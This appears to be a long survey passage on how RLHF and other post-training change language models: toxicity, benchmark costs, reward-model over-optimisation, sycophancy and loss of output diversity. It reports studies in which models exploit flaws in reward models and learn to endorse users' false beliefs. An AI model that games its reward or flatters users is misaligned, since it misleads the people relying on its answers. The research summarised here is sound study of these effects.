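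### Toxicity in later models

The InstructGPT figures describe a model that nobody had trained to refuse. Later models show larger drops. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base and instruction-following versions of two small open models, again with Perspective API:

| Model | Toxic prompts: base | Toxic prompts: after post-training | Non-toxic prompts: base | Non-toxic prompts: after post-training |
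|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 62.8% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 79.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores. That cannot be right, because the average maximum score for the base models on toxic prompts was only about 0.85. The percentages are probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in Gehman and colleagues' work. If so, part of the improvement may come from less varied samples. The average maximum also fell, from 0.84 to 0.56 for Llama on toxic prompts, but it too depends on how varied the samples are. Both models are small and several generations old, and the comparison covers all of post-training.

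An earlier experiment, in *HRLAIF* (2024), isolates the reinforcement learning stage, though it used AI feedback instead of human rankings. Given 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups, an SFT model produced replies that a classifier labeled toxic 1.84% of the time. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the share fell to 0.76%, and with a variant designed to improve harmlessness, it fell to 0.61%.

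An answer can be harmful without containing toxic language, as InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting illustrates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured harmful compliance and toxic wording separately. The researchers took finished Llama and Mistral assistants and trained them further on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. With more training, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. A fall in Perspective scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less willing to help with dangerous requests.

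### The alignment tax

RLHF also lowered some of InstructGPT's scores on standard tests. SQuAD contains questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph does not answer. DROP requires simple reasoning about a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages. Other tests covered translation from French and HellaSwag, a choice between possible continuations of an everyday scene. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter models scored:

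| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost benchmark performance and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level. It worked less well on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples: GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. Most of that decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

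Scores on SQuAD and DROP did not recover with a larger KL penalty, even when Ouyang and colleagues raised its coefficient, β, to 2.0 (a hundred times the usual value) on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the model's divergence from GPT-3 itself.

A likely reason is that the KL penalty acts directly only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, where it also limits the improvements that raters wanted. Training on pretraining passages exercises the model's other abilities directly and leaves it freer to change its answers to customers. For the same reason, using a large penalty to preserve variety may also sacrifice many of those improvements.

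Some of the measured alignment tax may come from answer format. DROP and SQuAD compare the words of each answer with those of a short target, so a correct answer written as a full sentence loses points. Bai and colleagues warn that rigid tests can misjudge RLHF models because their narrower output distributions may give little probability to any of the expected forms.

The loss in performance from RLHF also depends on model size. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, which did not mix in pretraining text, small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did as well as before when it contained some. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs. But performance can still drop on particular skills, as it did in mathematics for Tülu 3.

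### When a higher reward means a worse answer

All these gains depend on a reward model that only approximates human judgement. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how this happens in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

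They did this in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

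reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). It returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at ln d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

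For the true score to fall, the reward model must systematically overrate some kinds of answer, and strong optimisation must find them. Random error alone would not explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer selected for a proxy score 2 points above average then has an expected true score 1 point above average. Stronger selection would still raise the expected true score, by half as much as the proxy score.

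Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. Stopping sooner keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so avoiding over-optimisation may also preserve some variety.

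Bai and colleagues split their human comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one of the two. The reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to optimise the policies gave higher scores than the other. In a separate test, crowdworkers found that policies improved during training, but by less than the reward model predicted.

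Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Increasing K beyond about ln M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Data helps only slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 40%. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and neither they nor Gao and colleagues used human judges for the true score.

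### Length and flattery

A reward model can overrate length, as the work on Reddit summaries suggests. It can also overrate agreement with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants, and also found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

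As in the DPO example, a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose that the reference model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and that raters prefer endorsement to correction in 52.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.1/β). It endorses the belief 40% of the time with β = 0.1 and 97% with OpenAI's β of 0.02. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

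Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism in general and tested it. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones, when the average is weighted towards the highest rewards. The effect is small if the reference model almost never agrees with the error, because there is little for the training to amplify. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart.

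However, human preferences may not be the main source of the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

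These weak average preferences are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, because optimisation can amplify a small difference in reward. But the contrast between datasets suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Using AI feedback does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness led to 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 finished models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

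## How much more alike do the outputs become?

Two answers can differ in wording, in meaning or in the facts they imply. A model can lose one kind of variety and keep another, so the size of the loss depends on how researchers measure it.

### What each measure captures

Compare the sentence "Heavy rain ruined our trip" with three others:

| Second sentence | Distinct words among the ten | Relation to the first sentence |
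|---|---|---|
| A downpour spoiled the outing | 10 | Nearly the same meaning |
| Heavy rain improved our trip | 6 | Contradiction |
| The hotel served excellent breakfasts | 10 | Different topic, no contradiction |

The simplest measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Kirk and colleagues average this count over lengths of one to five words and adjust it for the length of the text, because longer texts repeat more words. The measure covers only wording, so the paraphrase in the first row gets the highest possible score, although it adds no new information, and the contradiction gets a lower one.

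A neural network can turn each text into a sentence embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) meant to capture the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers. By this measure, the paraphrase is close to the original, but the contradiction may be too, because embeddings largely reflect the topic.

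Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared embeddings with human judgement. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, correlated at 0.54, and matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model reached 0.61. For similarity of form, such as length and the use of lists, embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

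A third measure uses a classifier to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of answers scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. This measure detects disagreement that the other two miss, but it gives lower scores to answers that cover different topics without contradicting each other, like the third pair in the table.

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers, much as entropy did for the seasons. Put the similarities between n answers into an n × n table, divide every entry by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These sum to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

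Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two answers with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.8 gives 1.4 effective answers. Sixteen answers with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair give 2.7. The accuracy of the score depends on how well the similarities are measured.

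Some newer tests, such as NoveltyBench, count answers that differ in substance. In NoveltyBench, as *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a classifier compares each new answer with every previous one and judges whether the two are functionally equivalent, which roughly means that a user who has seen one gains little from the other.

### RLHF compared with imitation

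Kirk and colleagues applied the first three measures in a controlled experiment. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using data that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They compared SFT alone, SFT followed by reinforcement learning with PPO (with a KL coefficient β of 0.05), and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 sampling uses the reward model only to choose among finished summaries, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

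The instruction-following experiments used LLaMA 7B models that other researchers had already trained in a similar way. GPT-4 judged quality by choosing between each model's answer and a reference answer.

All three methods did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. Best-of-16 wrote the best summaries of both, followed by RLHF and then SFT. In instruction following, RLHF came first on every test set. Its advantage was clearest on the hardest set, where its performance fell much less than SFT's. That set contained requests with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. On a less unusual set, all three methods' performance fell by about the same amount when measured against the reference answers, though RLHF and best-of-16 gained about 3.5 percentage points in direct comparisons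 with SFT.

Overall, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 69–74% of comparisons, about as often as people agree with each other on this kind of task. But in a small check on 25 news articles, human labellers preferred the SFT and RLHF summaries to the reference equally often, 30% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred the SFT summaries 8% of the time and the RLHF summaries 24% of the time. The evidence for the RLHF model's advantage on news therefore comes mainly from GPT-4's judgements.

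RLHF greatly reduced the per-input diversity of the summaries in both wording and meaning. Across-input diversity fell only slightly. Kirk and colleagues published the LLaMA results as bar charts without exact values, but they gave figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Measure | Per-input: SFT | Per-input: RLHF | Across-input: SFT | Across-input: RLHF | Across-input: best-of-64 |
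|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (distinct n-grams) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logic (contradictions) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 (1/16) for wording, so the RLHF model wrote almost the same summary every time. The average cosine similarity between its summaries was 0.94, compared with 0.55 for the SFT model. If every pair had the average similarity, the 16 summaries would have a Vendi score of 1.4 after RLHF and 6.2 after SFT alone.

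The RLHF models still wrote different summaries of different posts. The largest model had the same across-input diversity after RLHF as after SFT, but some smaller models had less. With 125 million parameters, for instance, the score for meaning was 0.63 after RLHF and 0.73 after SFT. With LLaMA, best-of-16 had about as much across-input diversity as SFT, or more, in both wording and meaning. The reward model alone therefore does not explain why RLHF reduced across-input diversity.

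The contradiction measure fell sharply for OPT but did not differ meaningfully between the methods for LLaMA, so the near-total collapse in the OPT experiment is a poor guide to how much diversity other models lose. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers. RLHF also made the answers longer, which distorts the comparison. The sharp loss of diversity is therefore well established for short summaries but not for chat.

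Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that larger values led to lower per-input diversity and generally to worse summaries. This is surprising, because the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the SFT model, which is more diverse. With a large enough β, the best possible policy is almost identical to the SFT model and should be just as varied. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. The objective alone cannot explain the result, so the cause probably lies in how PPO optimised that objective.

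### Random numbers, games and poems

These experiments compare RLHF with SFT and leave out the base model. West and Potts compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat versions and with the Tülu 3 models, which have the same base. Unpredictable outputs score higher on their tasks, so a narrow distribution directly lowers the score.

In the simplest task, West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, though 7, which people also favour, was the most common. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often, and Meta's chat models chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models' answers.

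When the models listed ten random numbers in a single answer, the overall frequencies became much more even. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But the post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one set in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for every post-trained model. Someone who has seen the first nine numbers in a list without repeats can often guess the tenth.

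West and Potts also tested models at hide-and-seek. The model hid in one of seven places, and a program that read the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random wins six rounds in seven, or 86%. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 76% of rounds, and Meta's chat version won 31%. The Tülu version with only SFT won 53%, and the finished Tülu model won 33%.

The chat version also did much worse than the base model in rock-paper-scissors. Post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The effect of post-training on predictability can therefore depend on earlier events in a conversation, which a test that samples answers to isolated prompts will not detect.

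For creativity, the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. People compared pairs of poems in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, with 15 poems in each contest, five from each of three models:

| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
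| Tülu, after all stages | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The experiment covers only four topics, and each contest counts only the winning poem. Still, the ratings suggest how human feedback could make poems more predictable. On average, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so a reward model trained on such preferences would encourage pleasant poems but not original ones.

### Larger models tell less varied stories

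Larger models have learned more ways to continue a text, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that output becomes more varied with size only in base models, not in instruction-tuned ones. The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 at four sizes each, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama. Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time".

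Another language model then described each story with single-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. Springer and colleagues computed the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the results. These labels capture differences in content and aren't affected by paraphrasing.

Entropy rose with size in the base models and fell with size in the instruction-tuned ones, so the gap was widest for the largest models. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench with the first report of this pattern. They also tried prompts that should produce more variety, such as asking for ideas before the story or for several different stories in one answer. Asking for several stories in one answer raised the entropy, but the instruction-tuned models still varied less than the base models. Their diversity also still fell with size, except that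 Llama's stayed roughly constant when it wrote several stories at once.

One likely explanation is that larger models learn the post-training data more thoroughly. In separate SFT experiments, Springer and colleagues found that models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and that adding SFT examples reduced variety further. If those examples cover a narrow range of stories, a model that imitates them more closely will also write a narrower range. Imitation can therefore reduce variety without any reward model. The paper mainly proposes a training method that limits this loss.

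However, larger base models do not always produce more varied output. In West and Potts's test of single random numbers, the outputs of every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, were further from uniform than those of its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

A user who finds one chatbot repetitive could try another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps, using 100 requests that people had sent to a public chatbot. Each had many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto or a product description. The researchers drew 50 answers to each request from every model, at temperature 1 and with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and reported detailed results for 25 models.

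When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average embedding similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

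For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 from all the models. Those 50 came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 might come from one model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but that is a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and some vocabulary. They therefore took answers from 43 of the original models and measured the similarity between those that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when an algorithm grouped them by their embeddings.

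Answers with a similarity of 0.7 can thus still be varied. By the Vendi formula, 16 answers with 16 different ideas and similarities of 0.7 would count as only 3.9 effective answers. But this does not explain all of the sameness. Similarity was above 0.8 in 20–32% of pairs with different ideas, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found it above 0.8 in 61% of all pairs, even with a sampling method designed to increase diversity.

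The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in the original data and found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, although the answers appear to form two clusters, around time as a river and time as a weaver, in a two-dimensional plot. The rest used many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models, so this prompt is an extreme case.

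Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also favour that image. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Both papers also test mostly finished assistants without comparing them with their base models. Similar answers from different companies' models may come from shared web data or from training on each other's output, as well as from post-training.

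*Artificial Hivemind* does contain some evidence about reward models. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models and other automatic judges agreed less well with the average rating when they compared answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, reinforcement learning can favour the one with the higher score. Part of the drop in agreement is statistical, though, because nearly equal ratings leave little variation for any judge to predict.

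### Tests of models from 2026

Newer models still have this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors. The average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier results.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for one-word answers and checked whether they matched, which required no embeddings. It tested 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree.", with eight samples per prompt. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of the answers about tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of answers. When the prompt was "Pick a word.", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

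Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published surveys in which US students had listed examples of each. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Pooling repeated samples might exaggerate the difference, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete survey data. By that count, the models had 2.2 effective answers and the students had 8.9.

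The comparison is approximate because the students answered around 2004 and had to list many examples, while the models gave one. Human answers can also be narrow. In one of the two exceptions, 66% of the students named the United States when asked for a country, whereas the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Parikh scored each model by the average surprise of its answers in bits, treating the share of other models that gave the same answer as that answer's probability. A lower score means more conventional answers. Models adapted to play characters or modified by online communities averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from leading US companies. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00. The 25 models that allow users to switch off reasoning gave more conventional answers with it on, averaging 1.54 bits compared with 2.10 with it off.

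GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional with successive releases. Claude models did too at first, but the trend then partly reversed. When Parikh separated small models from flagships, the overall trend across the major companies was no longer statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues measured longer answers from five families of openly available models, with one release per family each year from 2024 to 2026. They used 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. The variety among a single model's answers changed significantly on 22 measures, falling on 17 of them. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures, growing on 14 of them.

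The second trend depends on the measure. The distance between models grew by 10% under sentence-by-sentence matching but shrank by 10% under the embedding measure. Some of the largest increases were in how models open and close an answer, which users may notice less than a difference in ideas. Most of the models were small, and their sizes varied from year to year, so these trends may not hold for the strongest systems.

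*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching materials written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with materials written by people. Even when the prompt asked for diversity, the models' texts were 66% more homogeneous than the human ones when measured by shared word sequences and 27% more when measured by embeddings.

Comparisons between finished models usually cannot separate the effects of post-training from differences in the base model. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census come closer because both descend from the same base. The earlier one, V3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement learning procedure, did so in only 7. Its answers were also far less conventional, scoring 3.23 bits compared with 1.61. Training after the base model can therefore increase variety as well as reduce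 it.

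## Which training stage removes variety, and is more lost than bad answers?

A finished assistant has usually gone through imitation, preference training and some form of reinforcement learning, and each stage could make its answers more alike. An early and influential account attributed this loss of variety to RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF to train the model in question.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

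In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

Text-davinci-002 answered the prompt "are bugs real?" with nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1. The reply was that there is no one answer to this question, and many of its tokens had a probability above 99%. Janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci, the original GPT-3, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the request often changed its most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, and the probability of that number ranged from about 10% to 70%.

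Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. The answers about bugs barely changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they kept the same message until an improbable token turned the rest into nonsense. Janus also edited the reply partway through and let the model continue from there. After most edits, the text still ended by leaving each person to decide whether bugs are real. Training had therefore done more than lower the model's effective temperature.

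Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, and added a correction to the post. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored samples from its models. A sample needed a rating of 7 out of 7 to qualify.

Human preferences can narrow a model's output even in this kind of training. In the season example, suppose raters give full marks to 40% of the answers that name autumn and to 20% of the others. Autumn makes up half of all samples but two-thirds of the top-rated ones, so a model that imitates those answers "autumn" two-thirds of the time. A second round of sampling and filtering would raise this to 80%.

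A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO against a reward model. That model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two further-trained models. However, two of the prompts imitated a computer session instead of a conversation, and all the models gave varied numbers on those two.

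The post also retested a story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot. Janus had found that text-davinci-002 kept continuing it by having the narrator walk out. In the new test, davinci did the same in six of ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating the same few sentences. But the test used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

The Conjecture researchers also made a theoretical argument. RLHF includes a KL penalty, and two distributions with a small KL divergence between them must have similar entropies. Plain fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it should narrow the output at least as much as RLHF does. In practice, the penalty may do little to preserve variety. The one OpenAI used for InstructGPT was too small to stop three of the four seasons from disappearing from the answers in the earlier example, and its reference model had already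 gone through supervised fine-tuning.

One commenter on Janus's post objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition in whole texts. The post includes an example from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Researchers there accidentally over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and all its stories then ended in a wedding party. Such a model may have many options for each word and still always reach the same ending. The commenter had also found that text-davinci-003 wrote only sentimental verse, whereas text-davinci-002 could vary its topics and forms. One of the post's authors replied that they had tried embeddings, but these placed similar completions far apart.

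*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) supports the commenter's impression. In 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, successive versions of GPT-3 became less and less able to write as different authors. But the versions differ in more than one training stage, so this result does not show that RLHF caused the decline.

A controlled comparison has to measure the same model after each stage, as O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) did in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They distinguished the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished texts, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. The two sides in the text-davinci dispute may therefore have been measuring different things.

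### Thirteen versions of one model

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, the openly documented family from Ai2, because Ai2 has released the model as it stood after each stage. All 13 versions have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model:

- Three Think models, which reason at length before they answer, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
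- Three Instruct models, which answer directly, taken after the same three stages.
- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

The thirteenth model is the base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested all thirteen on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 0.95. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

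Their main measure is semantic diversity, the embedding-based score that Kirk and colleagues also used. The table shows how it changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

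The average score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the Instruct model. The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The lower temperature explains little of this, since all models used the same settings, and the base model's diversity was only 11% lower under those settings than under its recommended ones.

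Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for nearly all of the diversity the Think models lost. The Instruct row has to be read differently because Ai2 started those models from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Training on a second set of examples then raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it.

DPO then removed 23 points from the Instruct models but only 4 from the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how little variety the Think models had left. But DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety from the Instruct models, about 37% compared with 11%.

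The averages combine tasks with very different results. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a piece of code will do, the Instruct models' diversity fell by 9 points at SFT and then by 63 at DPO. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DPO raised their diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. The same stage can have opposite effects on different tasks, depending on the training before it and what it rewards.

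Work on reasoning tasks also suggests that the imitation stage removes variety. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that during supervised fine-tuning, a model's first answer became more accurate, but pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples, fell quickly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

### Does reinforcement learning preserve variety?

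The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, as expected given that they changed much less than the others. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An automatic judge picked their stories over the base model's about half the time.

The 93% is also an average over six models with different rewards. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six lost about half of their diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% on average, but that average is high partly because the model's answers on CRUXEval were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, the average would be about 94%.

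More importantly, the experiment did not use RLHF. The rewards were mostly verifiable, and Ai2 used no KL penalty. Ai2 used DPO for the preference stage, and a GPT model judged some of the answer pairs for the Instruct models. The experiment shows that imitation can remove most of a model's variety before any reward is applied, but it doesn't measure what PPO with a reward model built from human rankings would have done next.

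Kirk and colleagues' experiment remains the better evidence on that question. They started from a model that had already been through SFT, and RLHF still made its summaries far more alike. Their result is compatible with the Olmo results, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. The order of the stages and the data used in each therefore affect how much of the loss a researcher attributes to RLHF.

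### Narrow examples

Both rounds of supervised fine-tuning used the same kind of loss on more than two million examples, so the method alone cannot explain why their effects differed. Karouzos and colleagues point to where the examples came from. Almost all of the reasoning examples for the Think models came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Those for the Instruct models came from more sources, including several generations of GPT.

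A model trained by imitation learns the variety of its examples as well as their content. If two teachers each answer the favourite-season question with "autumn" 90% of the time, a model that fits their answers perfectly will also say "autumn" 90% of the time, regardless of how its base model answered.

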